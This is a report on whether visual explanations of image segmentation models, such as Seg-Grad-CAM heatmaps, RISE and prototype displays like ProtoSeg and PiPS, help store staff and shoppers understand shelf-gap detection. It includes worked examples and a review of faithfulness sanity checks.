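# Whether visual explanations of AI image segmentation help store staff, shoppers and other non-experts

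## Segmentation, its explanations and what it means to understand them

Image segmentation is the computer vision task of assigning a class label, such as "bottle" or "empty shelf", to every pixel of an image. Radiologists use it to outline organs on scans, engineers of self-driving cars to separate road from pavement, and retailers to find gaps on their shelves. Segmentation models can have millions of parameters, and nobody can tell from those numbers why the model gave a pixel a particular label. Researchers in explainable AI therefore produce visual explanations, which are pictures meant to show what a model's output depended on.

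It is hard to say whether visual explanations of segmentation help people without AI training. Gipiškis, Tsai and Kurasova (2024) point out in *Explainable AI (XAI) in Image Segmentation in Medicine, Industry, and Beyond* that most work on explaining vision models concerns classification, where the model labels the image as a whole. No published controlled trial appears to have tested explanations of segmentation with store staff or shoppers, so conclusions about those two groups have to be inferred from other evidence, some of it only loosely related.

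### From photograph to mask

A one-million-pixel photograph shows a drinks shelf from which a customer has just taken the last bottles of one brand of lemonade. A computer stores the photograph as a grid of colour values. A segmentation model turns that grid into a second one, usually of the same size, with a label such as "bottle", "price rail" or "empty shelf" in each cell. The pixels that share a label form a mask. The "empty shelf" mask, when coloured in, is a patch with a slightly ragged edge that fills the space where the lemonade stood.

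A classification model would return one label for the same photograph, perhaps "shelf with gap", and leave the employee to find the gap. An object detection model would return labelled rectangles, which are often good enough, but a rectangle around a gap also includes part of any bottle leaning into it. *Panoptic Segmentation* (Kirillov, He and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes semantic segmentation, which gives each pixel a class, from instance segmentation, which outlines each object separately. Six identical bottles in a row form one region under semantic segmentation and six under instance segmentation, which matters for counting them.

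Recent models do several of these jobs at once. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from Meta that takes a short phrase, such as "yellow school bus", and returns a mask for every matching object, plus a yes-or-no label for every pixel. According to the announcement of a faster version, Meta's *SAM 3.1* (2026), the model on its own can handle "a hardcover book" but not "the second to last book from the right on the top shelf". Shelf stackers give each other directions in roughly this second form.

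Retailers care about segmentation mainly because of gaps on the shelves. Jha, Mahjoubfar and Joshi (2022), who work for the American chain Target, write in *Designing an Efficient End-to-end Machine Learning Pipeline...* that a customer who cannot find a product goes to another shop or buys nothing. *ShelfChange3D* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists segmentation among the current techniques for finding empty regions, along with object detection and attention maps. *RP2K* (2020), which presents a collection of product images, notes that a store often has more of the product in its warehouse while the shelf is empty. Even when the mask is correct, somebody therefore has to find out whether to refill the shelf or reorder the product.

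To score a mask, researchers compare it with a reference mask that they treat as correct. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area where the two masks overlap divided by the area that they cover together. Suppose the lemonade gap really covers 1,000 pixels. The model marks 1,100 pixels as empty, of which 900 lie in the gap and 200 spill onto a neighbouring bottle. Another 100 pixels of the gap stay unmarked. Then

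IoU = 900 ÷ (900 + 200 + 100) = 900 ÷ 1,200 = 0.75.

A score of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no overlap. The share of all pixels labelled correctly, a simpler measure, would be 99.97 percent here. A model that missed the gap entirely would still reach 99.9 percent, because the gap takes up so little of the photograph.

*Semantic Scene Segmentation for Robotics* (2024) lists two limitations of IoU: it does not measure boundary accuracy, and it does not separate false alarms from misses. A mask that left out a quarter of the gap and spilled nowhere would also get 0.75. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) adds that missed pixels lower the score more on small objects. If a model misses 100 pixels and makes no other error, the score is 0.9 for a gap of 1,000 pixels and 0.5 for a gap of 200. A store manager who hears that a system scores 75 percent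 may well conclude, wrongly, that this means three alerts in four are right.

### What a screen can show

An output overlay is the mask or detection box drawn over the photograph. On the drinks shelf, it might be a red tint over the space where the lemonade was. It shows the model's result but not the reasons for it.

A saliency map is a heatmap of the image areas that influenced the output, according to the method that computed it. Over the same photograph, the warm colours might lie on the gap, on the bare price rail below it, or on the shadow at the back of the shelf. Müller (2024) notes in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, a review of 68 user studies, that even an accurate map can show where the influence lies but not what the model does with the information there. If the price rail is highlighted, a viewer cannot tell whether its colour, its edge or the print on it influenced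 the output.

A prototype display shows part of the image beside similar parts of training images. *PiPS* (Adamczyk, Zapala and colleagues, 2026) shows one for a street scene with a bus and a person. Red boxes mark parts of the bus, and green boxes mark the matching parts in training images. For comparison, the paper also applies a saliency method to the scene, which produces one heatmap for the bus and one for the person. On the drinks shelf, a prototype display might put the dark corner of the lemonade gap next to the corners of other gaps. The viewer would learn that the model treats these patches as alike, but would have to guess in what way.

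In a shop, the word "heatmap" already has another meaning. *Heatmap*, a page from the store analytics company Aura Vision, defines it as a picture of customer activity, with colours from cool blue to hot red showing where people walk, linger and stop. Saliency maps commonly use similar colours, so a manager who sees a red glow over the lemonade could reasonably think shoppers spend a lot of time there.

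### Why an outline passes for a reason

Of these displays, people most easily mistake the output overlay for an explanation. Hasany, Mériaudeau and Petitjean (2024), in *MiSuRe is all you need to explain your image segmentation*, note that because a segmentation model's output already traces the objects in the picture, it is tempting to conclude that the important areas are simply those objects and that a separate explanation would be redundant. Saliency maps can reinforce this impression, since Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, found that heatmaps for segmentation typically resemble the mask. The terminology can also add to the confusion. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) counts segmentation masks as an explanation format, since some methods use them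 to outline the regions that were critical for another model's prediction.

But a model can draw the right outline by relying on something outside it. Dreyer and colleagues show a horse that a model segmented partly because of the hurdle in front of it. Gipiškis and colleagues cite a model that labelled the sky correctly mainly because of the trees nearby. The overlay looks perfect in both cases, but it doesn't show what would happen without the hurdle or the trees. Similarly, a model might mark shelf gaps correctly when a price rail runs beneath them, then fail on a promotional stand that has no rail.

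The label can also be wrong when the outline is right. For *From Pixels to Concepts*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited photographs to make 2,146 test cases in which an object kept its shape while its surface, surroundings or material suggested something else. The cases included a vase with a watermelon pattern and a teddy bear in snow. When asked to find a "polar bear" in the snow scene, SAM 3 returned a confident, accurate mask of the teddy bear. The study did not test groceries, but packaging often shows pictures of other things, and a neat outline around a carton is not evidence that the model has identified the right product.

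*Clinician's guide to trustworthy and responsible artificial intelligence in cardiovascular imaging* argues that a physician need not understand every step inside a network if they can check its output by eye, and gives segmentation as the example. The argument also applies well to store shelves. An employee who sees a red patch over a full row of bottles knows at once that the model is wrong, and a heatmap would not make that clearer. But this check works for only one photograph at a time, and only when somebody looks. It doesn't help staff predict which shelves the model will get wrong next week, and an explanation might.

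### Staff and shoppers

In this report, a lay user is a person without training in AI. Store staff and shoppers are both lay users, but they otherwise have little in common.

Staff check alerts repeatedly, and they know things about the stock that no camera records, for instance that the lemonade always sits far back because the shelf tilts. Over some weeks, they can learn how a system usually behaves without any explanation, by walking to the shelf and looking. An explanation is useful to them if it helps them learn this faster or saves them a walk to the shelf.

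When a self-checkout camera marks an item as unscanned, the shopper is in a hurry, with other customers waiting and no earlier cases to compare it with, and may feel accused of theft. An overlay that outlines the shopper's hand and the item shows what was flagged, so the shopper can respond. A saliency map over the same picture may just look like more evidence for the accusation. Nobody seems to have measured either reaction, but shoppers' circumstances differ enough from those of staff that a display that helps staff may not help shoppers.

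### Comprehension, trust and reliance

Comprehension here means how well a person can predict what the model will do. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, distinguishes this objective understanding from subjective understanding. Researchers test objective understanding with a task and measure subjective understanding through statements such as "I understand this decision algorithm".

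The best-known tasks come from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). In forward simulation, a person gets an input and an explanation and has to predict the model's output. The prediction is correct if it matches the model's output, even when the model is wrong. If the shelf is full but the model will mark a gap, the correct answer is "gap". A good test therefore needs plenty of images that the model gets wrong. If the model is right on 95 percent of the images, a participant who ignores the explanation and just describes the shelf will also score 95 percent.

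In the original version of counterfactual simulation, people say what would have to change in the image for the model to give a different output. More recent work, including *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), mostly uses a simpler form, in which people see an input, its output and an explanation, and then predict what the model does with an altered input. For example, they might predict whether the model would still mark the lemonade gap if someone covered the price rail. They can answer if they have grasped that the rail matters, but not if they have only noticed that the red patch is in the right place.

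Both tests suit classification better than segmentation, where the output is a grid of labels. An experimenter could ask participants to draw the mask they expect and score the drawing by IoU, or ask a yes-or-no question about a single gap. The yes-or-no question is closer to what a shop needs, but it leaves out most of the spatial detail that distinguishes segmentation from classification.

Trust is a person's stated willingness to depend on the model, and researchers measure it by questionnaire. For example, *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) asked people to rate sentences such as "I would trust the classifier completely" from 1 to 5. Reliance is whether the person acts on the model's output. A stock clerk may distrust a model but follow it anyway because checking takes too long.

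Reliance is appropriate when a person accepts the model's output where it is right and rejects it where it is wrong. It can fail in either direction, and each failure has its own proportion:

- Over-reliance is the number of wrong outputs that a person accepts, divided by the number of wrong outputs that the person saw.
- Under-reliance is the number of right outputs that a person rejects, divided by the number of right outputs that the person saw.

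An employee who accepts every output has an under-reliance of zero and an over-reliance of 100 percent, so either figure alone can mislead. In shelf monitoring, a model that misses a gap sends no alert, and an employee who walks past as a result has accepted a wrong output without seeing it. An experiment that shows people only alerts will miss this kind of over-reliance.

An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what drove the model's output. Its plausibility is how reasonable it looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful.

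People can judge an explanation's plausibility by looking at it, but not its faithfulness, because they can't see how the model works. They can only compare the heatmap with their own idea of the shelf. A heatmap that highlights the gap feels right even if the model actually depended on the price rail, while one that highlights the rail looks broken, though it may be more informative. *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (2021) makes the same point about medical scans, that an explanation should reveal the regions a model used, especially when they lie away from the target, since that is the sign of a problem. People who rate explanations by how much they like them will tend to mark down the ones that reveal such problems.

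Results from Kares and colleagues suggest how much people can overestimate their understanding of visual explanations. Participants learned to read one of three kinds of saliency map for an image classifier, and before the main trials 96 percent agreed that they had a good understanding of how to use the maps. They then judged which further images the classifier would get right. Even with the most helpful kind of map, they were wrong 37 percent of the time, compared with about half the time for random guessing. Performance differed significantly between the three kinds of map, though only by a few percentage points, while ratings of trust and satisfaction did not. The participants were graduates in information and communication technology who had instructions and practice trials, and nobody was waiting for them to finish.

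## How saliency maps and prototype displays are made for segmentation

The saliency maps that Kares and colleagues tested explained a classifier, which produces one score per class for the whole image. A segmentation model produces these scores for every pixel, so the photograph of the drinks shelf has a million "empty shelf" scores, each of which could have its own heatmap. Gipiškis and colleagues point out that nobody would look through thousands of heatmaps to understand one object. Most methods therefore add up the scores over a region, such as the lemonade gap, and explain the total.

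One survey sorts the methods into five families. Gradient-based and perturbation-based methods produce saliency maps, and prototype-based methods produce prototype displays. Counterfactual methods look for the smallest change to the image that would alter the output. Architecture-based methods change the network itself to make it easier to inspect.

### Seg-Grad-CAM step by step

Grad-CAM is a widely used method of making saliency maps for classifiers. *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping* (Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers, 2020) adapts it to segmentation as Seg-Grad-CAM. Seg-Grad-CAM's explanations are post-hoc, meaning that a program computes them for a finished model without retraining it.

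Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, which process a photograph in layers. Each layer produces a stack of coarse grids called feature maps. A high number in a cell means that a certain pattern is present at that place. For example, one feature map might have high numbers at dark recesses and another at bottle caps. These patterns emerge in training rather than being chosen by people, and many have no obvious name.

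Seg-Grad-CAM turns a stack of feature maps into one heatmap as follows:

1. Choose a set of pixels. It can be a single pixel, one object or the whole image. For the lemonade gap, it might be the 1,100 pixels that the model marked as empty.
2. Add up the "empty shelf" scores of those pixels.
3. For each cell of each feature map, compute the gradient of this sum, which is the rate at which the sum would change if the number in the cell rose slightly.
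4. Average the gradients within each feature map. This gives every map a single weight.
5. Multiply each map by its weight, add up the results and replace negative numbers with zero.

The program then stretches the small grid to the size of the photograph and colours it in. In symbols, if Y is the sum from step 2 and Aₖ is the k-th feature map,

αₖ = average of ∂Y/∂Aₖ over all cells of the map

heatmap = max(0, Σ αₖAₖ).

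Suppose there are only two feature maps with four cells each, [[2, 0], [1, 0]] and [[0, 1], [0, 3]], where the inner brackets are the rows. Let the gradients be [[2, 0], [0, 0]] for the first map and [[0, −0.8], [0, 0]] for the second. Their averages are 0.5 and −0.2, so the weighted sum is

0.5 × [[2, 0], [1, 0]] − 0.2 × [[0, 1], [0, 3]] = [[1, −0.2], [0.5, −0.6]].

Without the negative numbers, the heatmap is [[1, 0], [0.5, 0]]. It highlights the top left corner of the photograph, the bottom left corner half as strongly, and the right side not at all.

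The right side is cold because the pattern there has a negative weight and so counts against "empty shelf". A region that had no effect would look the same. A viewer therefore can't tell from the heatmap what nearly changed the model's answer, which would be useful to know about a doubtful gap.

The heatmap also depends on which layer of the network it is made from. Vinogradova and colleagues worked with a U-Net, a network that first shrinks the image to a coarse grid and then enlarges it again. They found the layers at the narrowest point most informative. Maps from the earliest layers mostly showed edges, and maps from later layers looked more and more like the finished mask. So whoever sets up the software partly decides how closely the heatmap resembles the mask, and an employee who sees only the heatmap cannot know this.

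The sky and trees example comes from this paper. When Vinogradova and colleagues made a heatmap for the class "sky", it was warmest on a tree. They concluded only that the tree may be informative for finding sky, and they did not remove the tree to see whether the mask would change.

### Keeping track of location

Averaging the gradients in step 4 discards their locations. In the worked example, the bottom left cell has a gradient of zero in both maps, so a slight change there would not affect the score. The cell is still highlighted because the first map has a 1 there and the whole map received a weight of 0.5, which came entirely from the top left cell's gradient.

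On the drinks shelf, this could happen with two dark recesses, the lemonade gap and a shadow at the far end. Someone who asked for an explanation of the gap might see both highlighted. Vinogradova and colleagues themselves noted that the heatmap can extend beyond the area of the photograph that could have influenced the chosen pixel.

*Seg-XRes-CAM* (Hasany, Petitjean and Mériaudeau) removes this flaw by multiplying every cell by its own gradient. In the example, the sum becomes [[4, −0.8], [0, 0]] and the heatmap [[4, 0], [0, 0]], so the bottom left is now cold. (The 4 has no special meaning, since the program rescales the colours.) The method builds on HiResCAM, a technique for classifiers, and adds an optional step that pools the gradients within windows by taking their mean or maximum. The result is the same as HiResCAM's if the window is one cell, and the same as Seg-Grad-CAM's if the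 window is as large as the feature map and the pooling takes the mean.

Hasany and colleagues compared settings by blacking out everything the heatmap did not highlight and running the model on what was left. In their examples, maximum pooling kept more of the photograph than mean pooling and let the model reproduce more of its original mask. They admit that their heatmaps tend to be too fine, so the highlighted area alone is often not enough for the model to find the object again.

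At about the same time, Rheude, Wirtz and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging CAM Algorithms for Explaining Medical Semantic Segmentation*, made nearly the same change without the pooling. In a street scene, Seg-Grad-CAM's heatmap for the cars also highlighted sky, trees and parts of the road, while theirs stayed on the cars. They count this as greater accuracy, although a model may well use the road to find cars. The cell with a gradient of zero is a better argument for their method than this heatmap. Judging heatmaps by eye is normal in this field, though. According to Gipiškis and colleagues, most papers with a qualitative evaluation just print heatmaps from different methods side by side and let readers judge them.

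Rheude and colleagues also warn that the heatmaps become harder to interpret where the mask contains false alarms or misses, but Gipiškis and colleagues consider explanations of segmentation most useful when the segmentation is wrong. If the model misses a gap, software that explains the pixels labelled "empty shelf" has nothing to explain there. Somebody who already knows about the gap has to select its pixels by hand.

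### Hiding parts of the photograph

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) makes heatmaps without access to the inside of the model. A program makes thousands of copies of a photograph, darkens random parts of each, runs the model on them and records the scores. A pixel's importance is the average score of the copies in which it stayed visible. In one example, a classifier had reported a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the heatmap for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

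A segmentation model returns a mask, so the program has to turn masks into scores. Hasany and colleagues compare the mask from the darkened copy with the mask from the original photograph and compute the Dice score, which is twice the area of overlap divided by the sum of the two areas. A high score means the two masks closely match, whether or not the original mask was correct.

Suppose the program makes four copies of the shelf photograph. The price rail is visible in two of them, which score 0.9 and 0.8, and dark in the other two, which score 0.3 and 0.2. The importance of the rail is (0.9 + 0.8) ÷ 2 = 0.85. A bottle cap on the shelf above is visible in the copies that scored 0.9 and 0.3, so its importance is 0.6. The rail will be warmer than the cap on the heatmap, even though the rail lies outside the gap.

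Four copies are far too few in practice, because the bottle cap's number depends mostly on chance. Hasany and colleagues used 2,000 per heatmap and note that small numbers tend to produce spurious explanations. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) describes a comparison that used RISE, with 4,000 copies, as a neutral reference for methods that depend on a network's architecture. If one run of the model takes a twentieth of a second, 4,000 runs take more than three minutes, which is too long for an employee checking one alert on a tablet in the aisle. Processing several copies at once shortens the wait. Seg-Grad-CAM needs only one run forwards through the network and one backwards.

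The darkening itself can also cause the model to make mistakes. Petsiuk and colleagues mention that a classifier may identify an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background as a balloon. Shelf gaps seem especially difficult because they are often dark already, so the lemonade gap may still look like a gap after it is darkened. The mask would then barely change, and the heatmap would make the gap itself look unimportant.

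More generally, the heatmap does not show whether the model needs several parts of the photograph together or only one of them, which matters for comprehension. Suppose one model marks the gap only when both the price rail and the shadow are visible, and another marks it when either is visible. Each of the two is visible in half of the copies, independently of the other. The first model finds the gap in 25 percent of all copies and in 50 percent of those that show the rail. The second finds it in 75 percent of all copies and in 100 percent of those that show the rail. In both cases, the rail and the shadow each score 25 percentage points above irrelevant parts of the photograph, so the two heatmaps are identical after rescaling. But if someone covers the price rail, the first model will miss the gap and the second will still find it. In a counterfactual simulation test, people have to predict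 exactly this kind of difference, and they cannot do so from the heatmap.

### Prototypes inside the network

Sacha, Rymarczyk and colleagues (2023), in *ProtoSeg*, build the comparison with training images into the network itself. Their model first reduces the photograph to a grid of points, each described by 64 numbers. It also stores ten prototypes per class, which are lists of 64 numbers too. For every point and every prototype, it computes

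similarity = log((d² + 1) ÷ (d² + ε)),

where d is the distance between the two lists and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.0001, a perfect match has a similarity of 9.2. At a squared distance of 1 it's already down to 0.7, and at 9 it's 0.1. Only close matches count for much.

Each class score is a weighted sum of these similarities. At the start of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. With these weights, a point with a similarity of 2 to an "empty shelf" prototype and 0.4 to a "bottle" prototype would score 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 for "empty shelf" and 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 for "bottle". The model enlarges the grid of scores to the size of the photograph and gives each pixel the class with the highest score.

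The prototypes begin as random numbers and change during training. Later, the program replaces each one with the closest point from a training photograph so that it can be shown as a picture. Sacha and colleagues also penalise prototypes of the same class for responding to the same area. On their photographs of everyday scenes, this reduced the average overlap (IoU) between the areas where two prototypes of a class responded most strongly from 48 to 27 percent. The masks also improved.

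ProtoSeg computes its scores only from the similarities, so its display shows quantities that the model used, which is a clear advantage over a heatmap computed afterwards. But each similarity compares two lists of numbers, and each list summarises a larger area of the photograph than the patch on display. Two gap corners might match because of the price rails just outside both patches, and the viewer would attribute the match to the corners. Some prototypes are also hard to describe. One prototype for "cat" responded to the edge of the animal, wherever that was.

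*Multi-Scale Grouped Prototypes for Interpretable Semantic Segmentation* (Porta, Dalsasso and colleagues, 2024) extends this design in a model called ScaleProtoSeg. The model has prototypes at four scales, from small details to large parts with their surroundings, and combines them into three groups per class. A group's activation is a weighted geometric mean of its prototypes' similarities. With equal weights, similarities of 4 and 1 give √(4 × 1) = 2, and similarities of 4 and 0 give 0. A group therefore responds only when all its prototypes with substantial weight respond. For cars, one group responded to the lower part, another to the upper part and a third to the main body.

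Three groups are, in principle, easier to take in than dozens of separate prototypes. Porta and colleagues did not test this with people, and argue that such studies are hard to scale up to segmentation because the feedback they require is so complex. They used numerical measures instead, with mixed results. Compared with ProtoSeg, consistency, which measures whether a prototype keeps landing on the same part of an object, rose from 35 to 39 percent on everyday photographs but fell from 34 to 31 percent on street scenes.

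### Prototypes for a finished model

A retailer with a working shelf monitor may not want to train a new one just to get explanations. PiPS, the method by Adamczyk and colleagues that produced the earlier display of a bus and a person, creates prototypes for an existing model.

Just before the output, many segmentation models describe each point of the image by a list of numbers, x, with one number per feature map, or channel. For each class there is a list of weights, w. The class score is the sum of the products of the two lists, plus a constant. PiPS multiplies both lists by the same matrix M, which rotates them. A rotation matrix times its own transpose gives the identity matrix, I, which changes nothing, so

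(xM)(wM)ᵀ = xMMᵀwᵀ = xIwᵀ = xwᵀ.

For instance, x = (2, 1) and w = (3, 1) give a score of 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. A quarter turn changes them to (−1, 2) and (−1, 3), and the score is (−1) × (−1) + 2 × 3, which is still 7. Every pixel keeps its scores, so the mask stays the same.

The rotation does change what each channel means. Before it, according to Adamczyk and colleagues, the image patches that go with a channel look random. They search for a rotation that makes each of the strongest channels respond in one small spot. They measure this with entropy, which is lowest when all of a channel's activity is in one cell and highest when it is spread evenly over the image. The search took about an hour on one GPU node for a collection of everyday photographs. For each channel, the program then keeps the training images in which the channel responded most strongly and most compactly, and takes the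 prototypes from these images.

To explain a new photograph, PiPS finds the point inside the predicted mask where a channel has its largest absolute value and draws a box around it. It shows the channel's prototypes alongside.

Adamczyk and colleagues restrict the search to the mask to keep the background out of the explanation. For a shelf monitor, this removes some of the most useful information. If the model recognises gaps by the price rail below them, PiPS will still place its boxes in the gap. A box near the edge may include a bit of rail, but the viewer can't tell whether the rail affected the prediction.

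Another problem is that the paper's procedure selects channels only by the strength of their response and never uses the classifier's weights. If one channel inside the lemonade gap has a value of 5 and a weight of 0 for "empty shelf", and another has a value of 2 and a weight of 3, the first adds nothing to the score and the second adds 6, but PiPS would rank the first one higher. Because the procedure ignores the sign of the response, it may even show a patch that counted against the class. The caption to the bus example describes the patches as features that influenced the model's decision, but the procedure does not guarantee this. Ranking the channels by value times weight would be a simple fix, since these products add up to the score exactly. The 26 people who rated PiPS displays could not have spotted the problem, because a patch can match its prototype perfectly and still have no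 effect on the output.

PiPS also works mainly with models whose last step is a weighted sum of this kind. Adamczyk and colleagues say decoders with a more complicated last step would be harder to adapt.

### What prototypes cost in accuracy

Adamczyk and colleagues present unchanged accuracy as the main advantage of PiPS. They compare methods by mean IoU (the IoU averaged over the classes) on PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs with 20 object classes plus background.

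| Base model | Added method | Mean IoU (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV2 | none | 77.69 |
| DeepLabV2 | ProtoSeg | 71.98 |
| DeepLabV2 | ScaleProtoSeg | 71.80 |
| DeepLabV3 | none | 85.70 |
| DeepLabV3 | Seg-Grad-CAM | 85.70 |
| DeepLabV3 | PiPS | 85.70 |

PiPS scored 14 points higher than ProtoSeg, but it used DeepLabV3, which was the stronger model to begin with. The two methods can be compared only by how much each changed the score of its own base model. ProtoSeg's built-in prototypes lowered that score by almost 6 points, while PiPS did not lower it.

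The 6-point gap also reflects other differences between the models. *DeepLab* (2016) reports 77.69 percent with a final step that cleans up the outlines, which ProtoSeg does not use, and 76.35 percent without it. The models also differ in their pretraining, the earlier, general training on other images. DeepLabV2 was pretrained on COCO, a collection of photographs with outlined objects, while the best version of ProtoSeg started from a classifier. When Sacha and colleagues also used COCO, ProtoSeg reached only 67.98 percent. Compared with DeepLabV2 without the clean-up step, ProtoSeg's best version scores about 4 points lower, and the version pretrained on COCO scores about 8 points lower.

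The 85.70 percent for DeepLabV3 also needs correcting. The PiPS paper lists it as a validation result, but the paper it comes from, *Rethinking Atrous Convolution for Semantic Image Segmentation* (2017), reports it for the separate test images and gives 82.70 percent as the best validation result. This doesn't affect the claim that PiPS leaves accuracy unchanged, which follows from the algebra.

For the same reason, the unchanged accuracy is not evidence that the explanations are good. A program that put random patches beside each photograph would also leave DeepLabV3 at 85.70 percent. Built-in prototypes do not always lower accuracy either. On ADE20K, a collection with 150 classes, Porta and colleagues measured 34.18 percent for ScaleProtoSeg and 34.00 percent for plain DeepLabV2.

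### Tracing a mask back to example photographs

Some segmentation models can segment a new class from a handful of examples, which researchers call few-shot segmentation. An employee might outline a new lemonade bottle in five photographs, and the model would then look for that bottle in other photographs without further training. If it marks the wrong thing, the examples may be the cause.

*Matching-Based Few-Shot Semantic Segmentation Models Are Interpretable by Design* (De Marinis, Kaymak and colleagues, 2025) introduces Affinity Explainer, which shows which parts of the examples a mask depended on. Many few-shot models compute a matching score between each point in the new photograph and each point in the examples. For each new point, Affinity Explainer converts these scores into shares that add up to 1 across the examples. It then divides each share by the total that the same example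 point receives from the whole new photograph.

The division lowers the values of example points that match everything. Suppose the new photograph has four points, and a patch of plain wall in an example gets a share of 0.6 from each of them. A patch of the label gets 0.2 from the one point on the bottle and nothing from the others. For that point, the wall's value becomes 0.6 ÷ 2.4 = 0.25 and the label's becomes 0.2 ÷ 0.2 = 1. The program averages these values over the mask and the network's layers. In the standard version, it also gives a negative sign to every value outside the employee's outline.

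When De Marinis and colleagues kept only the top 1 percent of example pixels according to these maps, one of the models lost about 12 points of mean IoU, compared with 55 points for a random 1 percent. In another case, a model had marked too much of a photograph. They compared the map for the predicted mask with the map for the correct one, found the part of the example that caused the false alarms, and reduced them by narrowing the outline. Store staff can't change the model's weights, but they could do something similar by retaking a photograph or redrawing an outline. De Marinis and colleagues did not try this with users.

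The maps cover only the matching step, and some models do much of the segmentation after it. GF-SAM and Matcher, two models that De Marinis and colleagues examined, use the matches to place a few points on the new photograph, and a decoder from Meta's SAM family then draws the mask around them. Weakening the strongest half of the matches on the object reduced mean IoU by 31 and 24 percent for these two models, and by 58 and 83 percent for two models that rely more directly on matching. If the SAM decoder includes the neighbouring bottle in the lemonade's mask, the map of the example photographs won't show why.

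## Why a convincing picture can be wrong about the model

An employee can see whether a heatmap is plausible, but not whether it is faithful to the model. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, sets a strict standard for faithfulness: an explanation should identify every region that substantially influences the output, and no others.

Suppose the model that marked the lemonade gap depends either on the gap itself or on the price rail below it, and the heatmap highlights one of the two. That gives four combinations:

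| The model depends on | The heatmap highlights | Faithful | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| the gap | the gap | yes | yes |
| the price rail | the price rail | yes | no |
| the gap | the price rail | no | no |
| the price rail | the gap | no | yes |

The employee never sees the left-hand column. The heatmaps in the top and bottom rows are identical, and so are the heatmaps in the two middle rows.

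An unfaithful heatmap is more dangerous when it looks plausible. If the heatmap wrongly highlights the rail, the employee loses some confidence in a sound model and walks to the shelf more often than necessary. This wastes time, but on each walk the employee sees that the model was right. If the heatmap wrongly highlights the gap, nothing prompts the employee to check. They conclude that the model detects empty space and expect it to work on the promotional stand, which has no rail. An engineer could discover the mistake by running the model on photographs without rails, but a lay user usually has only the heatmap.

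A heatmap on the rail is also hard to interpret. *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, by Müller, Thoß and colleagues, lists three possible reasons why a heatmap and a person's own view of an image differ: the model uses unsuitable areas, the heatmap misrepresents the model, or the person is mistaken about which areas matter. It also describes a study by Liu and colleagues (2023) in which people simply looked at pictures. Records of where they looked matched what a network depended on better than four explanation methods did.

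People can also miss errors when they judge whether a heatmap looks right. Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, asked 200 online workers to rate heatmaps for photographs of cats and dogs from 1 to 10. The ratings correlated weakly (0.27) with how well the heatmaps matched the animals' outlines, and somewhat better (0.43) with how well they matched the parts that other people had marked as important. Nobody rated any heatmap below 3. The raters were stricter about heatmaps that missed part of the animal than about heatmaps that also covered some of the background. So if a heatmap covers a gap on the shelf and some of the price rail, an employee may well overlook the rail.

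### Scrambling the model

The best-known test of saliency methods needs no participants. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and made a new heatmap after each step. Random weights erase what a network has learned, so a heatmap that stays the same cannot have depended on that learning.

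They also trained networks on shuffled labels, so the labels had nothing to do with what the pictures showed. The networks memorised more than 95 percent of these labels but did no better than chance on new images. Their heatmaps should therefore differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Grad-CAM and the plain gradient passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their heatmaps hardly changed, however many layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which traces sharp changes in brightness without a model or training data. Its output looked strikingly similar to that of Guided Backpropagation. On the drinks shelf, an edge detector would trace the price rail and the bottles on both sides of the gap, and many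 people would probably accept the result as a careful explanation.

The results for Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, depended on how the heatmap was coloured. In one example, a bird remained recognisable after several groups of layers had been randomised, but the signs of the values were scrambled almost at once. The signs show whether each pixel counted for or against the label. A heatmap in a single colour scale hides them, so a viewer would still see a bird and not suspect a problem.

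Later papers kept the basic idea but disputed what a pass or a failure means. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used specially made images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed on these images. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the outcome also depends on how the experimenter randomises the weights.

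Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that pure noise does very well in the test. A common measure of similarity between two heatmaps, A and B, contains the factor

2σ_AB ÷ (σ_A² + σ_B²),

apart from small constants. Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two heatmaps, and σ_AB is their covariance, which is high when they are bright and dark in the same places. The factor is 1 for identical heatmaps. For two unrelated patterns of random speckle it is about 0, which counts as an excellent result, because the heatmap seems to have changed completely. So a method can pass because its heatmaps are noisy.

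Binder and colleagues argue that a faithful heatmap should stay partly the same when the test randomizes the model's upper layers, because the lower layers don't change. If the lower layers don't respond to a plain wall, the wall cannot affect the output whatever the upper layers do, so a faithful heatmap will mark the wall as unimportant both before and after. In a separate test, they replaced parts of images with blurred copies and recorded how the model's scores changed. Guided Backpropagation did clearly better than the plain gradient in this test, although it had done worse in the test with random weights.

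*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the sanity checks necessary but not sufficient, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses weight randomisation only as a complementary diagnostic. Binder's results suggest that even "necessary" is too strong if a similarity score decides which methods pass.

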